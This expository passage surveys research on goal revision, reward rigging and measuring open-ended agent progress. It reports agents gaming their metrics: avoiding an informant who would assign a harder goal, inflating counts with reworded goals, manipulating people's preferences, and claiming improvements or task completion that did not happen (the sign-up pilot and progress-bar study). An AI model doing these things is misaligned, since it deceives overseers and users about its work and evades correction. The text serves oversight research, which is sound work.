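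Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. If the treasurer and the doctor each said "A" half the time, the agent couldn't change the odds by choosing between them. But if they answered independently, they would disagree half the time, and in those cases the agent's choice of whom to ask would decide its goal.

Armstrong and colleagues give an example of how an agent could exploit this. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins instead. With or without the swap, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent benefits from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

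Uninfluenceable learning is stricter. The right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can only help it discover them. For the charity, the fact might be what most of its patients wanted before the agent started work. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right and the agent knows how often each person gives each answer.

| Person asked | Says "A" if A is right | Says "A" if B is right | Chance of A after hearing "A" | Chance of A after hearing "B" |
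|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 98% | 82% | 54% | 10% |
| Doctor | 35% | 5% | 88% | 41% |

The treasurer still says "A" 90% of the time overall and the doctor 20%, but "A" from the treasurer is now weak evidence because he says it nearly every time. If the agent averages over the possible answers, weighted by how often it will hear each one, the chance of A is 50% whichever person it asks. It can't make the easy goal more likely by choosing the treasurer, so it has reason to prefer one person only if that person's answer is more informative or easier to get.

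Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid where they could collect money, worth 10 to a would-be banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a would-be doctor. An agent could learn which career was right for it by visiting either parent. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to avoid them. If it didn't ask, its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely, so it took the money for an expected reward of 4.9. By the correct standard, the doctor's, its reward was −0.1. A research agent with a similar rule might avoid showing its plans to a reviewer who would insist on the harder goal.

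The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved in a fixed way. An agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can simply write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that would have been written there had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. On the grid, an agent whose goal was whatever its mother would have said took the stethoscope directly and earned 0.9.

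This remedy requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while the agent is running. They also note that a rule like "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent".

There may also be no fixed fact about what a person wants. The student's taste for music may depend on whether she takes lessons, and the charity's views on reports may depend on how many it has read. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes such cases with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is a person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can earn different rewards under θ and θ′, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to the other. The paper argues that when preferences can change, existing alignment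 methods may systematically encourage AI systems to influence people in questionable ways. For example, the charity's agent might find it easier to persuade the doctor that she wants a report than to find a cure.

### A fixed rule for choosing goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes letting an agent's goals change while keeping the rule for choosing them fixed. A subjective function is a higher-order objective that scores possible goals based on the agent's state. Gershman wants such a function to lead the agent to a wide range of goals, favour those it can currently achieve, and reuse calculations the agent already makes. It should also depend little on how engineers describe the agent's state, and be hard to game through self-deception, such as declaring every state rewarding.

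His candidate is expected prediction error, which measures how much better than expected the agent will do. At each step, an agent that learns by trial and error compares the reward it gets, plus the value it now expects from the future, with the value it expected before. The discounted sum of these surprises is

U = V − V̂,

where V is the value the agent would really get from pursuing a goal and V̂ is its current estimate, which the calculation holds fixed. With values between 0 and 1, a goal worth 0.7 that the agent values at 0.2 scores 0.5. A goal it has mastered and values correctly at 0.9 scores zero, and so does an impossible goal that it correctly values at zero. The score resembles learning progress, but an agent that uses it avoids goals that will turn out worse than expected.

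If an agent made every state rewarding, it would soon expect the reward, and U would fall to zero. The charity's agent might score well on its first easy report, but the tenth would be no better than expected. An agent could still keep U high by learning slowly, so that its estimates stayed too low. To discourage this, Gershman gives some weight, α, to the value itself, so that the score becomes V − (1 − α)V̂.

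That weight brings back some of the original problem. If α is 0.1, a trivial goal with a value of 1 that the agent fully expects to achieve scores 0.1, while the learnable goal above scores 0.52. The agent therefore prefers to learn, but once it has nothing left to learn, it will return to the goals easiest to satisfy. The score also does not measure whether a goal benefits anyone, and the goal of finding a cure scores zero if the agent correctly considers it out of reach. Gershman's paper contains no experiments with artificial agents, and he says that the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

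### Rewards that evolve in a population

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) reports experiments in which agents changed their own rewards. The agents, called Ents, are animal-like and live in a simulated ecosystem with plants, where they eat, reproduce and die. An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven quantities, including food eaten, coins collected, offspring produced and pain. Food and coins each started with a weight of 0.3, although coins were useless and collecting them took time and energy.

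When an Ent becomes a mother, she compares the reward she has accumulated from each source with the amount she expected by her age. If she has received more, her offspring inherits a slightly larger weight for that source and a higher expectation, and if she has received less, the offspring inherits lower values for both. Only the weight on pain never changes, so the other weights can be compared against it. All the Ents share one policy, which they keep updating by reinforcement learning.

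Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins, from 10 every ten seconds to more than 100. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations died out, including those that could keep learning or evolve different bodies, because the Ents spent too much time collecting coins. When the rewards could change but the bodies could not, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast increase in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. The weight on coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food or reproduction to get them.

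Ignoring coins was a loss under the original reward function and sensible under the revised one, but almost any behaviour would be sensible if the weights had moved to favour it. The population's survival was a test that depended on neither set of weights. Survival also explains why the updating rule worked. Ents that happened to collect many coins passed on a greater liking for coins, so the rule could have reinforced the bad habit, but these Ents had fewer offspring on average, so their preferences spread less. A single agent that used this rule without such competition might raise the reward for whatever it already had plenty of.

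The rewards also adjusted to objects with other effects. When Bailey replaced coins with "vitamins" that gave energy and helped reproduction, the weight rose to its maximum of 1. With weak poison, it fell to about 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. With a stronger poison whose supply grew faster, all 12 populations died before their rewards could adjust. Fast coin increases also killed all 12 populations whose bodies could evolve, although 9 of 12 survived the slower increase. Changing a standard through trial and error can therefore be too slow when the old standard causes serious harm.

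Bailey found no systematic rise in the weights under steady conditions, even though the Ents could have given themselves larger rewards for the same behaviour. He suggests that the need to survive limits such increases, but leaves open whether it would in a more complex world. The method also changes only the weights on quantities Bailey had already listed. The Ents learned to value vitamins they had never encountered, but only because the reward function already included them.

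Survival is a suitable test for a simulated animal, but it may be a poor one for a research agent. Bailey suggests applying the method to firms, with bankruptcy in place of death, and to online creators, with audience size in place of reproduction. If the charity's agents survived only while donors kept paying, the method would favour whatever attracted donations, which might be the reports.

### Scoring a revision under both standards

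Neither the old standard nor the new one can always settle whether a revision is an improvement, but scoring the same work under both can show how much of an apparent gain comes from the change of standard. For example, someone could estimate the chance that each kind of work will meet each goal, then compare the estimates for the same work under the old and new goals.

| Work | Cures the disease | Produces a good report |
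|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 0.010 | 0.60 |
| Writing a report | 0.002 | 0.95 |

The agent's own success rate rises from 0.01 to 0.95, a gain of 0.94. With a for the experiments and b for writing the report, the gain splits into two parts:

v(b) − u(a) = [v(a) − u(a)] + [v(b) − v(a)] = 0.59 + 0.35.

The agent would have gained the first 0.59 by changing the goal and continuing its experiments, which would have produced a passable report anyway. Only the remaining 0.35 comes from doing different work, which cut the chance of a cure, the old standard, by four-fifths.

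Some revisions raise both scores, so they are improvements by either standard. The inequality at the start of this section applies only to an agent that was already doing its best, and an agent that has failed for a year may not have been doing its best. If it replaced "cure the disease" with "find an existing drug that slows the disease in infected cells", it might make progress on the new goal and become more likely to find a cure. But if the new score rises and the old one falls, somebody has to decide which matters more.

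A broader standard that stays fixed can sometimes decide between the old goal and the new one. If the charity's underlying aim is to reduce suffering from the disease, a vaccine could be better than a cure, and a report would count only as far as it helped patients. The student could ask whether she is doing useful work that suits her. But a broad standard is usually harder to measure than the goals it is used to compare. It may also need revising, and the agent would then face the same dilemma again.

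The charity could instead require approval for every revision that lowers the old score. The charity should name the approver before the agent starts work, so that the agent can't choose a lenient one, and have someone else calculate both scores. The agent could still influence the approver through its reports, so the charity might also ask a second doctor, who has read none of them, whether she would have chosen the new goal.

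## Measuring progress when there is no final score

An agent told to make a software library more useful cannot report that it is 60% finished, because the goal has no end point. Researchers therefore count the different things an agent has done, check whether it keeps meeting new challenges, or measure how well it can summarise what it has seen. These measures can show that an agent has stalled or is repeating itself, but it can score higher on all of them without getting better at anything useful.

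### Ten goals in a log

Suppose the library agent keeps a log of ten goals that it set itself and reached. The first was "sort a file by date", which the agent could do before the log began, and the next five were rewordings of it, such as "put a file in date order". The seventh was to guess which of four servers would answer first, and the eighth was to make a flaky test pass. The agent reached both by chance. It had to learn how to reach the last two, which were to repair a damaged file and to merge files whose columns have different names.

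To find out what has changed, the maintainers test both the current agent and a copy from before the log. Each version makes 50 attempts at each goal, using files that neither has seen.

| Goal | Entries in the log | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a file by date | 6 | 98% | 98% |
| Guess the fastest server | 1 | 24% | 26% |
| Make a flaky test pass | 1 | 48% | 52% |
| Repair a damaged file | 1 | 10% | 88% |
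| Merge mismatched files | 1 | 16% | 82% |

The raw count of goals reached is ten. Coverage, the number of different goals reached, is five. Two new skills pass the fresh test. All three figures are correct, but only the last measures what the agent learned. It also takes the most work, requiring 500 attempts and a saved copy of the old agent, and it doesn't show whether anybody wanted the files merged. The raw count takes the least work and is the easiest to inflate, because the agent can always reword a goal and count it again.

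### Coverage and quality-diversity scores

Coverage depends on what counts as different. In quality-diversity optimisation, an algorithm searches for a collection of solutions that work well and differ from each other. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes the usual method. Each solution has a fitness, which measures how well it works, and a descriptor, a short list of numbers describing its behaviour. For a walking robot, the descriptor might be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The designer divides the possible descriptors into a grid of cells, and the algorithm keeps the best solution it finds for each cell.

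Coverage is the number or share of filled cells. The quality-diversity score, or QD-score, adds up the fitness of the solutions in them:

QD-score = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …

*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) adjusts each fitness by the lowest possible value, so that filling a cell with a poor solution never reduces the QD-score, which is the total across all filled cells. Ten cells with a fitness of 0.3 and five cells with a fitness of 0.6 both give a QD-score of 3, so it helps to report coverage, or how many cells are filled, as well.

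Both measures reveal an agent that keeps returning to the same kind of solution, provided that the cells group solutions by the right property. The six rewordings fall into one cell if cells describe what the agent does to a file, but fill six if cells describe the wording of the goal. Dividing each cell into smaller ones can also raise coverage without any change in the agent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that when there are more possible objects than an agent could ever encounter, such a count depends entirely on how somebody has grouped them. A fixed grid does have an endpoint, when every cell is full, but the designer chose it and it may have little to do with the target.

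Luck inflates both measures if the algorithm tests each solution only once, just as it inflates the highest of 100 noisy grades. Suppose 100 solutions with a true fitness of 0.5 compete for each of 50 cells, and the test adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The QD-score will be about 37.5 instead of 25, and it will keep rising as the algorithm tries more solutions, even if they are no better.

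Flageat and Cully remove this effect with a "corrected archive". They run every surviving solution 512 more times and use the median results to place the solutions in a new grid. Some move to a different cell, because a lucky test can make behaviour look unusual as well as good. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the original grid an "illusory archive" for this reason. In the ten-goal log, the uncorrected QD-score is 5, since the agent has one recorded success in each of five cells. With the fresh success rates, it is 3.46. The old copy of the agent scores 1.96, so the improvement is 1.50, and nearly all of it comes from the two new skills.

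### Counting new challenges

Coverage of a fixed grid can't show whether a system is still inventing things its designer did not foresee. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) creates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. It makes new courses by altering old ones, and sometimes moves a walker to another course where it outperforms the walker already there. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring such a system by its accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS).

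A new course counts towards ANNECS if it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker the run has produced so far, and the system eventually solves it. Researchers therefore need a score for each course, limits for "too easy" and "too hard", and saved copies of the old walkers. The copies prevent the system from getting credit for forgetting a skill and learning it again.

Wang and colleagues ran two versions of POET for up to 60,000 iterations. The original version's ANNECS count levelled off after about 20,000, because it could build courses from only a few types of obstacle. The enhanced version could generate terrain of almost any shape, and its count rose almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which took the walkers longer to learn. A system that was becoming less able to generate new kinds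 of courses could produce the same curve, so ANNECS alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

They also had independent evidence that the courses were getting harder. They took courses from early, middle and late in the enhanced runs and trained new walkers directly on each, with as much computation as POET had used. These walkers could solve early courses but did far worse than POET on middle and late ones, so the later additions to the count were not just easy variations on the first few.

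The ten-goal log has an ANNECS of four if the limits are success rates of 5% and 95%. The rewordings do not count because they are too easy for the old agent. The two goals reached by chance count because a success rate of 24% or 48% is within the limits for suitable difficulty, and one lucky success qualifies as a solution. Requiring repeated success would reduce the count to two.

An agent could also raise ANNECS by memorising. Suppose each course is a corridor with 20 turns, left or right in a random order, which gives more than a million possible courses. Old agents usually get part of the way by luck, so a new course is neither too easy nor too hard. The agent learns its turns by trial and error, adds one to the count and moves on to the next course. If the agent learned to look where the corridor goes, every later course would be too easy and the count would stop rising. ANNECS can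 therefore be higher for a system that memorises than for one that generalises. A count of 100 also doesn't mean any single agent can do 100 things, and POET's walkers tended to specialise.

### Compression progress

Another way to recognise memorising is to measure how briefly an agent can describe what it has seen. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state the agent's model plus the number needed to record the data given the model. Compression progress is the reduction in this total.

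Suppose the library agent has recorded 1,000 loading times at 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits. It then finds a rule that predicts loading time from file size. Stating the rule takes 500 bits, and recording the difference between each loading time and its prediction takes 4 bits per loading time, so the new total is 4,500 bits and the progress is 5,500 bits. If the agent had instead copied all 1,000 loading times into its model, it would have moved the bits from one part of the description to the other and made no progress. Random static gives no lasting progress either, because it contains no rule to find.

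The measure needs a fixed set of data and an agreed way to count the bits in a model, which is difficult for a large neural network. It shows that the agent has found a regularity, but not whether the regularity matters to anyone. An agent that writes its own data can also plant regularities. It could generate a million digits with a short program, store them as raw data and later "discover" the program, saving more than three million bits. The maintainers could prevent this by counting only data that the agent did not create.

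Compression progress is known only after the agent has done the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can predict future progress, which would help an agent or its funders decide where to spend effort. They consider a string of data of length n̂ and the shortest description of it that anyone could find as the search allows more and more complex models. Let m̂ be the complexity, in bits, of the model that produced the last gain, and t the complexity that the search has reached. They prove that the probability of any further gain is

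2^(−(t − m̂) + O(log n̂)).

The chance of a further gain therefore roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity searched without finding one, and falls by a factor of about 1,000 over ten bits. The term O(log n̂) is an error that grows with the logarithm of the data's length. Because it is in the exponent, it can change the probability by a large factor, so the formula is a better guide to how fast the chance falls than to its value at any moment. The size and number of earlier gains hardly affect this chance, whereas methods that choose goals by learning progress, such as MAGELLAN, use the size of the recent change.

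The result depends on what kinds of data the world is likely to contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove it under two assumptions. The Length Prior makes a string's probability depend only on its length, while the Algorithmic Prior gives higher probability to strings that short programs can produce. The chance of a further gain falls at the same rate under both, but it is higher under the Algorithmic Prior. If the current description is 101 bits longer than the complexity searched so far, a further gain is about 100 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior as under the Length Prior, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times as large. A third assumption, the Speed Prior, also favours data that programs can produce quickly. The chance of a further gain is then close to zero from the start, since a better description would probably have turned up already.

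To convert bits of complexity into running time, the proof uses the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The "time since the last gain" in this theory is therefore also not ordinary time, and the theorem doesn't imply that an agent's prospects halve every week.

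To test more realistic running times, the researchers ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, allowing each program up to 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. The average remaining progress again shrank as the gap since the last gain grew, although the Speed Prior gave higher estimates than in the theory. These results support the general trend, but the outputs of tiny programs may be a poor guide to progress in medicine or software.

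Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect some subjects to behave differently. Weather and living things have regularities at many scales, so a long history of discoveries may predict the next one better than the date of the most recent one does. A long gap since the last discovery is a reason for a research agent to try something else first, but it doesn't prove that nothing is left to find. If funders adopted recency as their measure, an agent could also look productive by saving up its discoveries and releasing one each week.

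### Why outputs must be both novel and learnable

Compression progress measures what an agent learns from its data. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) instead considers what an observer learns from the agent's outputs. It defines a system as open-ended to an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable to that observer.

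The observer sees the outputs one at a time and uses the first t of them to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction and E its average over chance. The outputs are novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

For someone who stopped watching at t, there is always something harder to predict further ahead. The outputs are learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

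E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, seeing more of the earlier outputs always makes a given later one easier to predict.

A repeating pattern shows why novelty is necessary. Suppose an agent writes a calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker, then repeats these three forever. The observer's predictions improve at first, so the outputs look learnable. But no later output is harder to predict than the hardest of the three programs, so the outputs are not novel.

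Steady random static, like that on the noisy TV, fails for a similar reason. An observer who starts by predicting 0.2 for every pixel learns something, because the average squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.25 as the prediction approaches 0.5. But at every stage, the thousandth picture is exactly as hard to predict as the next one.

Other kinds of noise are novel, so learnability is necessary too. If an agent writes a random one-digit number on the first day, a two-digit number on the second and so on, the numbers become harder to guess, but seeing the earlier ones doesn't help anyone guess the later ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television that a remote control keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. By contrast, papers from a good research laboratory can be both novel and learnable. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find quantum mechanics very surprising,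 but less so after reading the papers in between.

No finite record can show that something harder will always follow, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations. Its behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training, so they describe it as open-ended for that period.

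An agent can satisfy both conditions without doing anything useful. It could invent a board game and add a rule every day that builds on the earlier ones. Someone who stopped reading after a week would find the later rules increasingly strange, while someone who kept reading could predict them better. Still, there may be nobody who wants to play the game. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

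### Information that earns reward

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the related objection that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. Their proposed definition is based on reward instead of an observer and applies to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts about its environment.

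Zhu and Van Roy's main concept is the bit-equivalent of a reward, the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that reward on average. Suppose one of eight buttons gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Pressing a button at random earns 1/8 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires 3 bits, enough to pick out one button from eight. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

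The eight buttons are not open-ended because, whatever the reward, the agent needs at most 3 bits of information about it to choose a button. This remains true if each button gives a different reward and the agent learns every reward to a thousand decimal places, since the extra digits don't help it choose. Any finite set of actions has a similar limit.

Zhu and Van Roy give an endless row of switches as an example of an open-ended problem. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1, but about 16% of them are positive, so the agent can always do better by finding more good switches. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can use at most 100 bits of information. One that applies a standard exploration method to the whole row at once turns on so many bad switches that its losses have no limit. The agent that succeeds starts with a few switches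 and gradually considers more.

Under this definition, the board game adds nothing unless the reward depends on it. A reward function that always returns 1 has a bit-equivalent of zero, so an agent gets no credit for making success automatic. But an agent that writes its own reward function could reward itself for entering ever longer passwords that it first has to find in its files. The bit-equivalent would keep growing even though the passwords open nothing.

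Like potential-based shaping, the definition needs a reward function, which open-ended targets lack. It also needs a probability for each possible environment, and it doesn't yet cover environments that change or that respond to earlier actions. Hughes and colleagues' definition needs no reward function, but it doesn't specify who the observer should be.

### Who should be the observer

Observers can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Hughes and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. An expert player finds its strategies surprising and can learn from them. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never find them novel, and an average player eventually can't follow them well enough to learn from them.

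An agent can in principle be its own observer, but one with poor records, like the small agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, would mistake its old ideas for new ones. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) rules out novelty that comes from forgetting by restating the novelty condition for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed at time t. Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must choose the measure of error in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's outputs and judge something else.

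For the software library, the natural observers are the maintainers and users, because the work is meant for them. The maintainers could test for learnability and novelty by splitting into two groups. One group would read the agent's first 10 changes and the other its first 30, and both would then predict what changes 40 and 80 do. If the group that read 30 changes makes smaller errors on both predictions, the changes are learnable over this period. If the group that read 10 makes larger errors on change 80 than on change 40, that is some evidence of novelty.

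Human observers forget, and a capable agent could produce work that only another machine can follow. Such an agent might still be open-ended by its own standard long after people had stopped learning from it. Hughes and colleagues argue that human observers should take priority for safety, since people can't oversee work they don't understand. But a standard based on human observers would count some real discoveries as failures until somebody explained them.

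### When a language model decides what is new

People can't read thousands of outputs, so researchers often use a language model to judge novelty or interest. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) adds a third condition to ANNECS, that a language model must consider the new task interesting. This could exclude the random corridors and the guesses about servers, which meet the original two conditions.

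However, a language model also proposes the tasks in OMNI-EPIC, and another compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards those it judges uninteresting. If similar models propose, filter and count the tasks, they may share blind spots. A high count would then show that the system produces tasks that such models rate as interesting, which is weaker evidence than a count by an independent judge.

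The count also depends on the judge's instructions. In an experiment in *OMNI* (2023), GPT-3 at first judged reworded tasks uninteresting. The researchers then told it that the agent did not understand language and saw each rewording as a completely different task, and GPT-3 judged the rewordings interesting. The change made sense for choosing training tasks, because the agent did have to learn each wording separately. But a user who wanted files sorted by date would gain nothing from the other five entries in the log. A judge might count five different goals in that log with one set of instructions and ten with the other.

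Herrmann and Schmidhuber also object that the tasks people find interesting may not be the ones an artificial learner can learn most from. Even a language model that judges interest as people do can't predict how much the learner, or the model itself, would gain from a task. Its judgements are also least reliable in fields people have not explored, where an open-ended system might be most valuable.

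*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language-model judge with a simpler count of action types. It tests ValuePlanner, an agent that operates in a simulated home with no assigned task and chooses its own goals to satisfy a set of values, such as achievement or looking after its surroundings. The judge scored how much the agent's actions served those values. ValuePlanner averaged 17.1, and the best of four other methods averaged 11.9. The researchers also counted the types of action ValuePlanner used, to check that it was not just repeating one highly rated action. It averaged 16.1 types, compared with 10.6 for the most varied alternative.

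The count needs no judge and would expose an agent that wiped the same table all day, but not one that did sixteen pointless things once each. The researchers also asked 13 people to choose between pairs of runs, and found that their choices correlated strongly with the judge's scores. That is good evidence for the scores on runs like these. But ValuePlanner uses a language model to criticise and revise its plans according to the same values, and four rounds of criticism raised its score from 12.4 to 17.1. Some of that rise could come from plans that language models rate more highly than people do. The researchers could check this by asking people to compare plans from before and after the criticism.

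A change of judge can also look like a change in the agent. If a newer model replaces the judge halfway through a run and accepts more tasks as interesting, the count will rise faster even if the agent works as before. The maintainers can avoid this by keeping the same judge and instructions throughout, or by having the new judge rescore the whole log.

Even a judge that is right most of the time can produce a misleading count, because an agent can easily write many rewordings. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 40 new skills and wrongly accepts 5% of rewordings. If the agent submits 200 rewordings, the judge will accept about 10 and the count will be about 50. If it submits 2,000, the judge will accept about 100 and the count will be about 140, most of them rewordings. The maintainers could estimate this error by secretly adding their own rewordings to the log and seeing how many the judge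 accepts.

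## Checking an agent's reported progress against outside evidence

Suppose the library agent writes in its log that large files now load faster for users. A maintainer can have a language model read the log and judge the claim, or can time the new version on a few users' computers. The timing is an external check, a test whose result depends on evidence that the agent cannot write or alter. External checks usually take more work than reading a log, so maintainers would like to know when a model judges logs well enough to replace these checks.

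### What a reader of the record can know

According to one argument, no evaluator, however able, can reliably verify progress from the agent's record alone. Like the LLM judges described earlier, an evaluator that sees only the record gives identical records the same verdict, even if files load faster for users in only one case.

An evaluator that can't verify an agent's claim may still guess well whether it is true. For example, an experienced programmer who reads that the agent removed a redundant pass over the file will expect faster loading and will usually be right. How much accuracy she loses by reading only the agent's record depends on how often changes that look good turn out to be good.

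The argument also assumes that the record would look the same in both cases, but often it wouldn't. If the agent claims that the manual is now under 500 words, an evaluator that has the manual can count them. When the software that runs an agent logs the output of every command in the record, the agent can't edit a timing result later, although it still chose what to time. An evaluator with its own tools can also time a file itself instead of relying on the record.

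### Fifty-four claims of improvement

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) measured how well a judge performs when it can read everything except the outcome. The paper is a preliminary draft by independent researchers, and the experiment is a small pilot.

In Park and Choi's experiment, an agent edited a website's sign-up pages to persuade more simulated visitors to join. In each of six cycles, it changed the pages and explained why, and an evaluator either accepted the new version or restored the last accepted one. A simulator calculated sign-ups from four features of the pages: a clear sign-up button, page size, number of steps and text length. The simulator used the same visitors throughout a run, so luck couldn't affect the comparison between versions. Park and Choi put it on a separate network and confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't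 reach it.

The experiment compared three evaluators over three runs each. The first accepted any change that the agent called an improvement. The second was a judge model, stronger than the agent, that read the full pages, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could put visitors off. The third accepted a change only if the simulator counted more sign-ups than before.

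The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 30 of them, or 56%, the simulator found none.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted without a real gain | Best average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator's count | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The sites started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, so they improved under all three evaluators, mostly because the agent made large, obvious improvements at the start. The simulator's count is zero because of the rule for accepting changes, so it isn't a finding.

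Four of the nine changes that the judge accepted reduced sign-ups. In one of them, the agent added a styled banner and a list of benefits. The judge thought this made the page clearer, but it also made the page heavier, and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge also rejected three of the eight changes that helped. The judge could work out the size of a page from the text, but it had no way to learn how much these visitors minded a heavy page.

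The sample is too small to show how good the judge was. It accepted five of the eight helpful changes and four of the ten harmful ones. Picking nine changes at random would do at least as well about 32% of the time. Even if the cycles had been independent, which they weren't, four harmful changes out of nine accepted would be compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

The same judge made no such mistakes on a second task, where every change it accepted met a further requirement. The agent had to meet five stated requirements, such as exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text, and the judge could check all of them by reading the pages. In an earlier version of this test, 17% of the changes it accepted were useless, but the judge had received only part of its input and had not seen the exact changes. Supplying the missing information removed the errors.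 Accepting changes based on the agent's own claims still failed on this task, as half of the accepted changes achieved nothing.

Together, the two tasks are good evidence that the judge had trouble with the sign-up pages because it lacked information, but they don't show that a judge always succeeds when it has the information. Park and Choi cite a study in which no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably caught agents that falsely claimed to have finished, even though a program could check the outcome.

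The researchers may have built the result into the simulator by deciding that heavy pages would lose visitors. They acknowledge that different weights would change the 44%, but argue that plausible ideas also fail on real websites, where by some reports about two-thirds of the changes that experts favour bring no benefit or do harm. A gap is therefore likely on real sites too, but its size is unknown. The researchers also changed their main measure from the one in their draft plan, which counted an accepted change as false progress only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. That measure would have given every evaluator a rate of zero on this task, because all the useless changes the evaluators accepted did harm. Counting harmful changes is more sensible, but the plan was not as fixed as a preregistration should be.

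The simulator's count could also be the wrong standard. When the agent removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address, sign-ups rose by 7, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. Park and Choi's analysis counts the rejection as a mistake, though many site owners would agree with the judge.

### Why a report that is always positive carries no information

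A report is informative only if the agent would be less likely to make it when it is false. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds of a real gain after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the gain is real / chance of the report if it isn't).

The agent's changes helped in 24 of the 54 cycles, so before reading a report, the chance that a given change helped is 44%. The agent reported an improvement every time, whether or not the change had helped, so both chances in the fraction are 1 and the fraction equals 1. The chance is therefore still 44% after reading the report.

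The agent's constant claims of success would be uninformative even if it were wrong less often. If 95% of its changes helped and it claimed success every time, a reader could be 95% confident in each claim, but only by knowing the agent's success rate, which somebody would have to measure another way. The reports wouldn't show which changes were in the other 5%. The judge's verdicts, however, varied. If we take the pilot's small numbers at face value, the judge's approval multiplied the odds of a real gain by (5/8)/(4/10), or about 1.6, which raised the chance of one from 44% to 56%.

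In one run that relied on the agent's own claims to decide which changes to keep, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer quotation and text about the service's popularity, lowered them to 91. The agent recorded all six as improvements, so its owner could not have used those claims to identify which changes to undo.

An agent that always claims success can still write a useful report if it accurately describes what it changed, because a reader who knows the users can judge from that description whether the work succeeded. Requiring the agent to report some failures would not help by itself, since it could choose at random which work to call a failure.

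### Reporting how far a task has got

An agent can misreport its progress even when it has the correct facts. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), Wang, Wang and Wu asked agents to report what stage of a task they had reached as they worked. Many systems for running agents use such reports to decide whether to continue. In one example, an agent had to restore a customer's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 but declared the task complete, and the system stopped.

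The main test used customer-service tasks about telephone and internet problems from the τ²-bench benchmark. The researchers told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still needs information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or finished. Before looking at each tag, they determined the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and reading the environment's state. That state can't show whether an agent has enough information to act, so they accepted either of the first two tags before the first change.

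Four of the eleven models that took the full set of tasks nearly always left out the tag. The others made different mistakes at different stages.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
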